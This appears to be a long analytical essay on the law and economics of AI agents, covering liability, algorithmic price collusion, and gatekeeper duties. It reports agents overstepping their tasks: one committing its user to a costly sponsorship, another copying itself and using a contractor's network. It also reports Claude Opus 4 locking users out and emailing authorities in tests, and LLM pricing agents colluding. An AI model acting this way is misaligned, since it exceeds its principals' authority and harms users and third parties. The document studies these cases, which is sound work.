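California's AB 316 stops a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a defence in itself. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes using the log of the exchange between user and agent to find where the agent strayed from its task. In one case Yao discusses, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The log would help a court see that the task included arranging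 access but not buying a sponsorship.

Yao's method works well for dividing responsibility between one user and one developer, but it helps victims of a collective failure much less. The logs of the ten agents on the shared service would show that each agent did what its principal had asked, and each principal could produce its log in its own defence.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a party that contributes to harm but faces no liability will invest too little in prevention. Its example is an organisation where the person who approves an agent's last step carries the risk, while the designer of the faulty memory system carries none. It also claims that no jurisdiction has deliberately allocated liability across these parties. This is slightly overstated, since Colorado passed a law in May 2026 that divides fault between AI developers and deployers in certain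 discrimination cases.

### Where the blame goes

Juries have to assign fault to someone or something, and an AI system can't pay damages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave each of 199 Americans two cases from a set of four that included a scam with a cloned voice and an agent that deleted business data. The participants divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI system. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case.

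The researchers then explained that an AI system can't bear legal fault and asked participants to divide it again. One participant had given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Without the AI, the participant gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, so the company's share fell. On a loss of $100,000, the victim would bear $25,000 instead of $10,000.

Among the verdicts that had blamed the AI, 73% moved some of that blame to the victim or the user, which was too much if the company should have taken all of it. If everyone's share should have grown in proportion, 27% moved too much. Participants decided alone, without a jury's discussion, and every case had an identifiable victim. The experiment is therefore more relevant to who pays for a traceable harm than to harm with thousands of contributors.

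Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. A victim could then collect the whole award from any one of them. A company 1% at fault might have to pay nearly everything if the others had no money. This protects victims when some defendants can't pay, but it doesn't solve Holmström's problem, because a company that pays can often reclaim the others' shares. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that small developers would also face larger risks.

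The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive similarly treats software, including AI systems, as a product and allows courts to hold several liable companies jointly responsible for the same damage. According to Nguyen and colleagues, strict liability covers AI products released from 9 December 2026. Victims still have to show that a product was defective, and the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not slow websites or high prices. If ten agents work as designed but together overload a service, the directive does not apply, because no agent is defective and a slow service is not a type of damage it covers.

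### Rules beforehand or damages afterwards

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability and regulation on four criteria as ways to control harm. Applied to AI agents, these criteria favor liability for concentrated harm and regulation for diffuse harm.

| What matters | One agent deletes a company's data | Thousands of agents slow a service |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk | The operator knows its own agent best | Only the service sees the total traffic |
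| Whether the injurer can pay | Often, if it is an established company | Many principals may be small or anonymous |
| Whether the victim will sue | Probably, because the loss is large and obvious | Almost never |
| Administrative cost | A rare lawsuit costs less than inspecting every agent | Counting requests costs less than thousands of lawsuits |

Shavell had government regulators in mind. For a slow website, the service is better placed to make the rules than they are, since it has the traffic data and can refuse a request immediately.

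*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using both regulation and liability is generally better than using either alone. In the model, regulators know too little about each party's risk, while some harms never lead to lawsuits and some defendants can't pay. A service could cap requests to control ordinary traffic and still sue an operator whose agent damaged its database while staying under the cap.

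### Repairing liability

Class actions let many people sue together, so a lawyer can pursue harm that no victim would sue over alone. They work if one defendant caused enough of the harm. If a case costs $500,000 to bring, the defendant must have caused at least 25,000 incidents like the one on the timetable service for the total harm to match the cost. A large provider whose agents caused a million of them would owe $20 million and be worth suing. A thousand small operators whose agents caused 1,000 incidents each would do the same total harm, but each would owe only $20,000.

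In 1980 the Supreme Court of California applied market-share liability to a drug that had harmed the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. A daughter could no longer prove which company had made her mother's pills, so the court let her recover from the makers in proportion to their sales. Applying this rule to AI providers would bring back the incentive problem of equal shares. If a provider with a tenth of the market spent $500 to prevent $1,000 of harm, it would save only $100 in damages.

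Strict liability would cover harm from agents that were careful but too numerous or too active. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) lists it, along with shared and vicarious liability, as a way courts already handle cases where causation or foreseeability is hard to prove. But someone still has to bring the claim and connect the loss to a defendant.

A charge on the total harm avoids that step. The economist Kathleen Segerson proposed it in 1988 for farm pollution, because a regulator can measure pollution in a river more easily than runoff from each field. In the shared program, each of the ten companies would pay for all losses above the $200 that careful work leaves. Nobody would pay if every agent tested its code, but if one skipped the test, each company would owe $100, including the nine that had done nothing wrong. Ten companies that know one another might accept those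 terms, but thousands of strangers probably wouldn't, because any one of them could raise the charge for all the others.

Compulsory insurance, like that for drivers in most countries, would help when defendants can't pay. An insurer could also charge more for risky agents, or refuse to cover an operator that kept no logs. But insurers base premiums on the claims they expect. If nobody sues over two cents, insuring against such claims costs almost nothing and gives the operator no reason to change.

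### A company for every agent

Corporate law avoids much of the trouble of dividing blame by making the firm pay, whichever employee was at fault. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests that similar structures could work for groups of agents. This would help when the agents have one owner, because that owner can change how they all behave. But the ten principals on the shared service are separate and have no common budget.

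Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, apply the corporate model directly to AI agents. They imagine an assistant that offers to speed up its user's home internet. The user agrees, and the assistant creates seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection, and nobody can establish which agent approved this.

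They separate two tasks. Thin identification links each action to a human who may have to answer for it, while thick identification picks out a lasting agent with stable goals that the law can reward or punish. They propose doing both through the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate to have legal effect.

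Liability is meant to work because the A-corp has its own money to lose. An AI manager needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, so it has a reason to avoid paying damages and to give the certificate only to agents that share those goals. Arbel and colleagues expect badly run A-corps to lose their resources and disappear. They also expect that voluntary adoption would not be enough.

Kolt is more doubtful that penalties can work on agents directly, because agents don't value money by default, and teaching them to value their own funds could put them in conflict with their principals. A penalty on the principal already matters to a loyal agent that has been told about it, so the second kind of identity adds little. An A-corp could also have as little money as any other shell company, so it would need a minimum level of capital or insurance.

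Registration would give the timetable service a verified owner to bill and make it harder for one principal to pose as a hundred, but it would not lead the service's users to sue over two cents.

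## How should competition law treat pricing algorithms that never agree?

In the United States, buyers who overpay because sellers fixed a price can recover three times their loss, but only if the sellers agreed on it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits any contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty also covers "concerted practices", a looser kind of cooperation that still requires some contact between the firms. Loyal pricing agents can keep prices high without any agreement or contact between the firms.

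### Why sellers may copy one another

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. One owner raises the price by two cents, and the other sees the sign and does the same. If they arranged this by phone, they committed a crime under US law. If they only watched each other's signs, they broke no law, though drivers pay the same in both cases.

The US Supreme Court held in 1954 that parallel conduct doesn't by itself prove a conspiracy. In tacit collusion, a few firms keep prices up because each sees that they all gain from it. The Court described this in 1993 as "not in itself unlawful". The EU's Court of Justice has accepted since 1975 that firms may adapt intelligently to their rivals. In its 1993 *Wood Pulp* judgment, it added that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them.

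The legal scholar Donald Turner gave the classic defence of this position in 1962, arguing that a seller that considers how its rivals will react is behaving rationally and that a court can't sensibly order it to stop. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that sellers who hold prices up together have in effect agreed, so the law could punish them. But in 2015, as a federal appeals judge, he ruled for mobile phone companies accused of fixing the price of text messages, and wrote that tacit collusion does not violate the Sherman Act.

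US plaintiffs therefore need evidence, called plus factors, that makes an agreement more likely than independent choice. Examples are records of meetings, or a price rise that would have been foolish unless the firm knew the others would follow. Since the Supreme Court's *Twombly* decision in 2007, plaintiffs have also had to allege enough facts to make an agreement plausible before they can demand a company's internal documents.

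Competition law applies as usual when software carries out an agreement that people made. In 2015 David Topkins pleaded guilty to fixing the prices of posters on Amazon, where he and other sellers had agreed to use algorithms that coordinated their prices. Cases are harder when each seller has its own program and nobody has agreed to anything.

### How two programs learn to keep prices up

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates two firms that sell similar products, each costing 1 to make. If each firm takes the other's price as given, both charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92.

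A program using a method called Q-learning sets each firm's price. It keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from every price in every situation. There are 15 possible prices, and a situation is the pair of prices from the last round, so the table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 cells. After each round, the program updates one cell:

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate for the new situation).

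Each program picks either the price with the highest estimate or, to learn more, a random price. The chance of a random pick is 67% after 100,000 rounds and 2% after a million. The programs can't communicate, and their code contains no reference to collusion.

On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% the monopoly profit, two firms reached 85%, three reached 64% and four reached 56%.

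To find out why neither program undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price. If both charge 1.78, each earns 32.3 per round for every 100 potential customers, according to the paper's demand formula. If one cuts to 1.58, it earns 35.5 in that round. The other then drops to about 1.55, the first does the same, and each earns 25.4. The program that cut its price has gained 3.2 and then lost 6.9, and prices usually take five to seven rounds to recover. The price cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of the tests.

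Programs that had no memory of past prices, or that gave little weight to future profits, charged close to the competitive price. This fits the idea that the threat of retaliation kept prices high.

### Is this realistic?

At one typical setting, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take eight years for a shop that changed its price every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues presented their result as a proof of concept and pointed out that prices started rising much earlier. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) finds that more advanced algorithms reach collusive prices much faster in some runs of the same market.

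Researchers also dispute whether the programs learned to punish. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) stopped the programs' learning and then paired programs from separate runs. Coordination fell by 80%, so each program had learned to deal with one particular partner. They conclude that prices stay high because neither program tries the price cuts that would raise its profit. This is hard to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues' calculation that, on average, the best possible reply would have raised a program's profit by well under 1%. Prices end up high in both papers.

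Prices can also rise without any threat. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies simpler software that estimates demand from past sales and then picks the most profitable price. Suppose both firms in Calvano and colleagues' market charge 1.47. If one firm alone raises its price to 1.57, its sales fall from 47 to 37 per 100 potential customers. If the other firm happens to raise its price to 1.57 at the same time, the first firm's sales fall only to 46. In the second case, software that ignores the other firm's price would estimate that a higher price loses few customers, and would raise the price again.

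This matters for the law, because a rule against punishing rivals would miss firms that overcharge by mistake.

### Petrol stations and language models

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) summarises a study by Stephanie Assad and colleagues of places with two competing stations. Profit margins rose after both stations adopted the software, but not when only one did. The rise was gradual, as it would be if the programs were learning. But the researchers didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set their prices.

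Language models don't need years of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put GPT-4 agents in Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 rounds. The prompt instructed each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit and did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a computer.

Prices rose above the competitive level under both prompts the researchers tried. One prompt repeated the goal of making a profit, and the other added that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. The first led to higher prices than the second, sometimes above the monopoly price, although those agents also knew that lower prices sell more. A company could therefore unintentionally raise its prices by rewording an instruction.

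The agents' written plans sometimes mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether these statements affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence such as "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war". The agent then charged substantially more. The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2 and in auctions.

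Most experiments still involve two sellers, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* notes that theory and laboratory studies of people both suggest collusion is harder with more sellers. The evidence is strongest for markets with few sellers that can see one another's prices.

### When competitors use the same software

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Renters and the US Department of Justice accused it of using landlords' confidential data to recommend rents to their competitors. The landlords were at least linked through the software. In 2023 the judge in the renters' case refused to dismiss it, because firms that control much of the market could plausibly harm competition by exchanging such data.

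The Justice Department settled with RealPage in November 2025. According to Mondaq's *2025 Antitrust Round-Up*, the terms bar RealPage from marketing algorithms that use competitively sensitive data less than a year old or related to active leases. A court-appointed monitor supervises the company. A federal judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

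The renters' settlements created a fund of $359,925,000, according to the official website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). Strupp (2026) reported on 3 November that the court had approved them (*Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settling defendants deny wrongdoing, and no court has decided whether they broke the law. The cases changed what RealPage's software may use, but left open whether landlords who accept recommendations from the same program have agreed with one another.

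Hotel guests in Las Vegas had less success when they sued hotels that had licensed the same pricing software from a company called Cendyn. A federal appeals court ruled against them in August 2025 because buying the same software is not in itself an agreement that restrains trade. Each hotel could ignore the software's recommendations, and the guests had not shown that it pooled the hotels' confidential data. The court's reasoning still allows cases like the one against RealPage, but it gives little help to buyers whose sellers each run a separate agent.

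### What the new state laws reach

California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to "common pricing algorithms", which are tools that two or more people use and that rely on competitors' data to influence a price. The law forbids using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone to adopt the price it recommends. According to National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, courts will have to decide what counts as coercion, because the law doesn't define it.

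AB 325 also makes it easier to start a case. A complaint must make a conspiracy plausible, but it need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Morgan Lewis's *California’s Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) warns that this standard might not apply in federal courts. Since a violation still requires conspiracy or coercion, Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* says the law probably forbids little that was legal before. Two sellers could still legally use separate programs that learn to keep prices up.

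New York went further for housing. A state law that took effect in December 2025 forbids landlords to knowingly or recklessly set rents by following software that performs a "coordinating function". RealPage sued, and on 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily stopped the state's attorney general from enforcing that provision. She treated rent recommendations as commercial speech, which the US Constitution protects, and objected that the provision did not distinguish public from confidential data, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026).

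The decision is preliminary, and she called it a "close call". A separate ban on helping landlords agree not to compete remains in force, and private plaintiffs can still sue. The attorney general asked her on 14 October to reconsider, and by the end of the month RealPage had urged her to refuse.

New Jersey's FAIR Act, which takes effect in July 2027, may survive such a challenge more easily because much of it concerns nonpublic data. It also bars software providers from facilitating "tacit or express agreements" among landlords, according to National Law Review's *New Jersey Enacts Laws Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and Consumer Cost Protections*. That wording comes closest to covering collusion without an agreement. But the Act applies only to rents, and most of it probably wouldn't cover a landlord's own program that reads public listings.

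### Banning a pricing rule instead of an agreement

*Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, a 2018 paper by the economist Joseph Harrington, proposed prohibiting certain pricing algorithms whether or not anyone had agreed to use them. Investigators can run a program to see whether it would punish a competitor's price cut, which a court cannot find out about a manager by reading the manager's mind.

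He suggested three steps for deciding what to ban. Researchers would first let learning programs compete in simulated markets until some runs ended in high prices and others in competitive ones. They would then look for features that appear only in the programs behind high prices, such as cutting prices for several rounds after a rival does. Finally, they would ban those features and check whether prices fell and the market stayed at least as efficient. The final step protects useful software, such as a program that lowers the price of food about to expire.

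A list of forbidden features is easy to explain to firms, but it can go out of date. Programs that overcharge because they misread demand would pass a test for retaliation. A language model also has no fixed pricing rule to inspect, since rewording its prompt can change its prices.

### A test on the prices themselves

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose examining a seller's data instead of its code. Their test uses regret, the extra profit a seller could have made by charging a different price while its rivals' prices stayed the same. The table applies this measure to the market Calvano and colleagues simulated, with profits per 100 potential customers.

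| Price both sellers charge | Each seller's profit | Most it could have earned against that rival price | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 0 |
| 1.60 | 27.2 | 27.8 | 0.5 |
| 1.78 | 32.3 | 35.5 | 3.2 |
| 1.92 | 33.7 | 41.0 | 7.2 |

A competitive seller has no regret, and regret grows as prices approach the monopoly level. A seller that doesn't undercut because it expects retaliation fails the test, since retaliation is left out of the calculation. The test therefore forbids sellers from considering how rivals will react. Turner thought no court could forbid this, but software can follow an instruction to ignore rivals' reactions.

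The auditor calculates regret separately for each price the seller used, which is called calibrated regret. Suppose both sellers charge 1.47 in half the rounds and 1.78 in the other half. Comparing a seller's record with the best single price for all rounds gives a regret of about 1.2. Calculating regret separately for each price gives 1.6, all of it from the rounds at 1.78. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, a second paper by Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), shows that a rival can manipulate a seller into charging too much if the seller passes only the single-price test.

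The auditor must also estimate what the seller would have earned at prices it rarely charged. The first version of the test required the program to try every price occasionally. If a program charges 1.60 at random in one round in a hundred, the auditor can count the profit from each of those rounds a hundred times. A thousand rounds would contain only about ten such trials, and a shop that sets prices daily would take almost three years to produce them. The second version doesn't require the program to try every price, but the auditor assumes the highest regret that the records allow, so a seller can't pass by never testing a lower price.

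### False alarms, costs and evasion

Whether a price passes depends on the seller's costs. A price of 1.78 fails if the product costs 1 to make, but it would be the right price to charge against a rival's 1.78 if the product cost 1.35. An auditor will miss overcharging if it accepts inflated costs, and will accuse an honest firm if it underestimates them.

A seller can also have regret because its price is too low, as when a new shop charges little to attract customers. Buyers benefit from that, so a regulator should act only when the better price was lower than the one the seller charged. Sellers whose software makes statistical mistakes also fail the test, as *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes. Buyers overpay in that case too, but ordering the seller to fix its software seems fairer than treating it as a cartel member.

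Audits cost money because firms must keep detailed records and will sometimes charge the wrong price when they try prices at random. A regulator could limit these costs by auditing only large sellers in markets with few competitors. When competition authorities review mergers, they already consider how easily the remaining firms could coordinate, and they could use the same assessment to choose which markets to audit.

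The test can also penalise the wrong firm. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites research by Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay showing that prices rise for everyone when one seller's software reprices faster than its rivals'. The slower seller has little reason to cut its price when the fast one will respond immediately. The fast seller passes the test because its price is the best reply to its rival's, so it has no regret. The slow seller fails because its price is higher than the best reply, even though the difference in speed caused the problem. A limit on how often sellers may change prices would fit this case better.

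Firms could evade a rule about algorithms by having an employee approve each recommendation or by handing the decision to an outside vendor. A test based on prices applies whoever or whatever set them. California's definition also includes software that only recommends a price. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, who warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But where liability requires an agreement, a firm is not liable if its agent learned to charge more without one.

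### Could a seller's agent refuse to overcharge?

A developer could train or instruct a pricing agent never to charge more than the best reply to its rivals' current prices. Suppose one firm in the example adopts such an agent while both charge 1.78 and earn 32.3 a round. It earns 35.5 in the first round, but only 22.2 a round once its rival responds and prices fall to 1.47. Sellers would avoid that agent if they could choose another, so the limit would last only if a law, a marketplace or every major developer imposed it on all sellers.

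A general instruction to care about others is a poor substitute for the best-reply rule. Concern for the other seller would push prices up, and an agent that valued buyers' gains as much as its own firm's profit would charge 1, the cost of production, and earn the firm nothing. The best-reply rule is more precise than such an instruction or the written ban that had almost no effect in the Cournot experiment. A regulator could check compliance with the same regret test, without knowing what the agent cares about.

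Marketplaces can instead make undercutting more profitable. Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest (2023) studied how a platform can reduce the harm from learning algorithms by changing how it displays products. If the platform shows sellers to more customers after they cut their prices, a loyal agent has a stronger reason to cut.

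## What could AI agents take from the duties of lawyers, auditors and brokers?

A pricing agent that must not overcharge still works for its seller, but within a limit that protects buyers. Lawyers, auditors and brokers have long worked under similar limits, serving paying clients while having to refuse to assist, check for or report certain kinds of wrongdoing. Legal scholars call intermediaries with such duties gatekeepers.

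An AI agent with comparable duties would fall between the loyal agent and the prosocial one. It would pursue its principal's interests without weighing everyone else's, but it would owe outsiders a few specific duties. These duties are conduct rules, which govern observable actions regardless of motive. For example, a court can sanction a lawyer who misleads it without asking whether the lawyer cares about justice.

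### When refusing to help is enough

*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) examines when the law should penalise people who neither commit a wrong nor gain most from it, but could have prevented it, often by refusing to cooperate. For example, a pharmacist can stop a sale by refusing a forged prescription, without calling the police.

Kraakman set four conditions for this to work:

- penalties on the wrongdoers themselves don't deter serious misconduct;
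- gatekeepers don't already have enough reason of their own to prevent it;
- they can and will stop it, whatever the client wants and whoever else the client could hire;
- the law can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Pharmacists meet the last two fairly well, because a phone call can expose a forgery and every other pharmacist has the same duty.

*A Framework for Identifying Internet Information Gatekeepers* adds that gatekeepers usually don't benefit from the misconduct, and may have better information or more authority than the state. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) is more sceptical, arguing that gatekeeper liability is worth having only if it deters wrongdoing more cheaply than suing the people and companies responsible, which is hard to establish. The case for gatekeeper liability is stronger when the wrongdoers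 are anonymous or can't pay, which may be true of many agents' principals.

### Lawyers must know before they tell

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules that US states adapt. They describe a lawyer as a representative of clients, an officer of the legal system and a public citizen. A lawyer must normally keep a client's information secret, but may reveal what is necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, or to prevent a crime or fraud that uses the lawyer's services and will cause others substantial financial loss.

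The comments to the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* give the example of a client who has accidentally released toxic waste into a town's water. The lawyer may warn the authorities if people could become seriously ill, but should first try to persuade the client to act, where practicable, and should reveal no more than necessary. A Minnesota lawyer who stays silent doesn't break this rule, but under North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information*, a lawyer must speak up to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury.

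Lawyers owe courts more than they owe the public. Under Kansas Courts' *Rule 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal*, a lawyer who learns that a client has given false evidence must privately urge the client to correct it. If that fails and withdrawing from the case would not repair the damage, the lawyer must tell the court, even if this means revealing confidential information. Without this duty, a client could make the lawyer a party to the fraud by insisting on silence.

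This duty applies only when the lawyer knows the evidence is false. A lawyer who only believes it is false may still present it. Lawyers should resolve doubts in the client's favour, but should not ignore an obvious falsehood. The rules also vary by jurisdiction. According to the D.C. Bar, a Washington, D.C. lawyer's duty to correct their own false statement does not apply when the correction would breach confidentiality.

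There are few figures on how well these duties work, partly because a client who drops a plan on a lawyer's advice leaves no public record. After the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, the SEC required lawyers for listed companies to report evidence of serious violations to senior executives and, if necessary, to the board. It also proposed that lawyers should withdraw if their warnings were ignored, and that the SEC should be notified, but it did not adopt that part after the profession objected.

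### Auditors report in stages

An auditor checks a company's accounts for the benefit of investors, but the company pays the bill. The U.S. Code's *§ 78j–1*, which Congress added in 1995, sets out what an auditor of a listed company must do on finding signs of an illegal act:

1. Work out whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and how it could affect the accounts.
2. Tell management, and make sure the board's audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.
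3. If the act is material, nobody has taken proper action, and the failure would justify resigning or departing from the standard audit report, report this to the full board.
4. The board then has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If no copy arrives, resign or send the report to the SEC within one more business day. An auditor who resigns must still send it.

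Private parties can't sue the auditor over what these reports to the SEC contain.

Arthur Andersen had this duty when it audited Enron, an energy company that used partnerships to hide debts and losses. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. In November 2001 Enron cut its reported profits for earlier years by nearly $600 million, and it filed for bankruptcy the next month. Andersen had staff inside the company and could have refused to approve the accounts. But unlike a gatekeeper with nothing to gain, it would have risked losing a client worth $52 million a year.

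In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The firm, which had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the business.

Congress responded in July 2002 by changing auditors' incentives. Auditors may no longer sell bookkeeping, financial software design and several other services to the companies they audit. The partner in charge must rotate off the audit after five years. Independent directors on the audit committee, instead of managers, hire and pay the auditor.

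Few auditors have reached the last stage of the reporting duty, a report to the SEC. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted only about 30 such reports between 1996 and May 2003. Some companies may have fixed the problem after an earlier warning, but some auditors evidently neglected the duty, since the SEC has brought proceedings against auditors for doing so, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies from 1996 to 2004. Auditors exposed about 10% of them, and employees about 17%.

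### Brokers report on suspicion

Brokers already have to block dangerous orders under the market access rule that failed to stop Knight Capital. They also have to report possible crimes to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit. The reporting rule, in the eCFR's *Reports by brokers or dealers in securities of suspicious transactions*, covers transactions of $5,000 or more when a broker "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the transaction involves or hides money from crime, is designed to evade reporting rules, has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, or uses the broker to commit a crime.

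The broker has 30 days to file a report, or 60 if it can't yet identify a suspect, and must not tell the customer about it. The law protects brokers from being sued over a report and allows penalties for failing to file one, so it is safer for them to report too much than too little.

Banks, brokers and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The Bank Policy Institute, a banking trade group, surveyed 19 banks on their 2017 reports and found that law enforcement followed up on a median of 4%. The group wants lighter reporting duties, and the figure understates how much the reports are used because investigators can search them without contacting the bank. It still suggests that many reports are of no use. In a model by the economist Előd Takáts, very high fines push banks to report weak suspicions, and the important reports get lost among them.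 He called this problem "crying wolf" and suggested lowering the fines and charging a fee for each report.

### Agent, developer or platform?

An AI system could act as a gatekeeper itself, or the law could give the duty to a company that supplies it.

| Possible gatekeeper | What it can detect | How it can stop the wrong | How easily the user can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its instructions and its own steps | Refuse a step | Very easily, by choosing another model |
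| The model's developer | Patterns across many users of its own service | Train the model to refuse, or close accounts | Easily while rivals offer similar models |
| The hosting platform | Identity, payments and traffic, but often not the purpose | Suspend the account | With more effort, or not at all if no substitute exists |

The agent has the most detailed view of the task, but a user can divide a fraud among several agents so that none of them sees enough to recognise it. Clients can similarly withhold facts from lawyers.

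An even greater difficulty is that users can replace an agent that refuses. If five competing models each independently refuse a harmful request nine times in ten, a user who tries all five gets help 41% of the time. Anyone can also download an openly released model and train it to stop refusing. A client can dismiss a lawyer too, but every other licensed lawyer has to follow much the same rules. A duty on agents would need to cover competing models in a similar way, through a law or an agreement among developers, and even then it would miss models that people run privately.

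Platforms are harder to avoid. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* argues that intermediaries that carry, host or index other people's content allowed US authorities to curb the worst online harms with light regulation. *The New Gatekeepers* describes how agencies already make large firms inspect the companies they deal with and punish their violations. It warns that a poorly designed arrangement could give the enforcing firm power without accountability. The same concern applies to Cloudflare's control over crawlers.

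A developer or platform that charges by use would earn more the busier its agent is, so it could face some of Andersen's temptation. Companies might also buy an agent with built-in legal checks mainly to look careful. *Compliance Gatekeepers*, by Eckstein and Shapira, argues that authorities should treat a wrongdoer more leniently for relying on outside experts only if those experts face a real threat of liability, or are at least subject to transparency. The same condition would suit vendors of supposedly law-abiding agents.

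### Agents that refuse to break the law

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that developers design advanced AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions serve their principals. The law of agency assumes that human agents must obey the law themselves and answer for breaking it, which stops principals from profiting while others bear the harm. An AI agent can't go to prison or pay damages, so under the proposal its design has to provide some of the restraint that fear of punishment gives a human agent.

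*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) places the question of why AI agents should obey the law within an emerging research field, legal alignment. Obeying the law is difficult for agents partly because many laws depend on intent, which *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes does not carry over straightforwardly to AI systems. Laws also conflict between countries, and lawyers often disagree about what a law requires. The lawyer's standard of knowledge would help, because an agent could refuse what it knows to be illegal and tell its principal about doubtful cases. It would miss some violations but be less likely to block lawful work.

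### Limits in developers' published rules

Some developers already publish limits on what their models will do for a principal. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, its Claude models should consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in their position. The constitution's standards include not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf. A few absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons, apply whatever a user or business customer wants. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly ranks the company's own rules above the instructions of businesses and users.

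These documents resemble a professional code, but a bar association or court can take away the licence of a lawyer who breaks that code. A developer writes its own rules, judges whether its own model follows them, and can revise both the rules and the model. Publishing the rules does let outsiders compare a model's conduct with the standard its developer has chosen.

### Should an agent report its user?

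In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 had sometimes gone further than refusing, by locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement. This happened in tests that gave the model access to computer tools, evidence of serious wrongdoing and an instruction to act boldly. Many people objected to an assistant that might inform on them. Anthropic's researchers replied that the behaviour appeared under unusual test conditions and not in ordinary use.

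Kushal Agrawal and colleagues later tested whether several models would report staged misconduct. Reporting rates varied widely between models. They rose when the prompt encouraged the agent to act morally, and fell when the task was more complex or the agent had clear options other than reporting. A user therefore could not easily predict when an agent would report.

Supporters of reporting can point out that refusal doesn't protect anyone if the user switches models, and that employees exposed more frauds than auditors did. But an employee can usually ask colleagues and check documents, while an agent may see only a folder of files that someone could have faked.

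Even a fairly accurate agent would raise many false alarms. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks, ten of which involve serious crime, and they recognise all ten but wrongly suspect one innocent task in a thousand. They would send about 1,010 reports, 99% of which would accuse innocent people.

Professional duties also provide a more orderly way to raise concerns than emailing a journalist. Lawyers try persuasion first, and auditors go to management and then the board. Brokers do report secretly, but to a specialist agency that can investigate before anyone faces an accusation.

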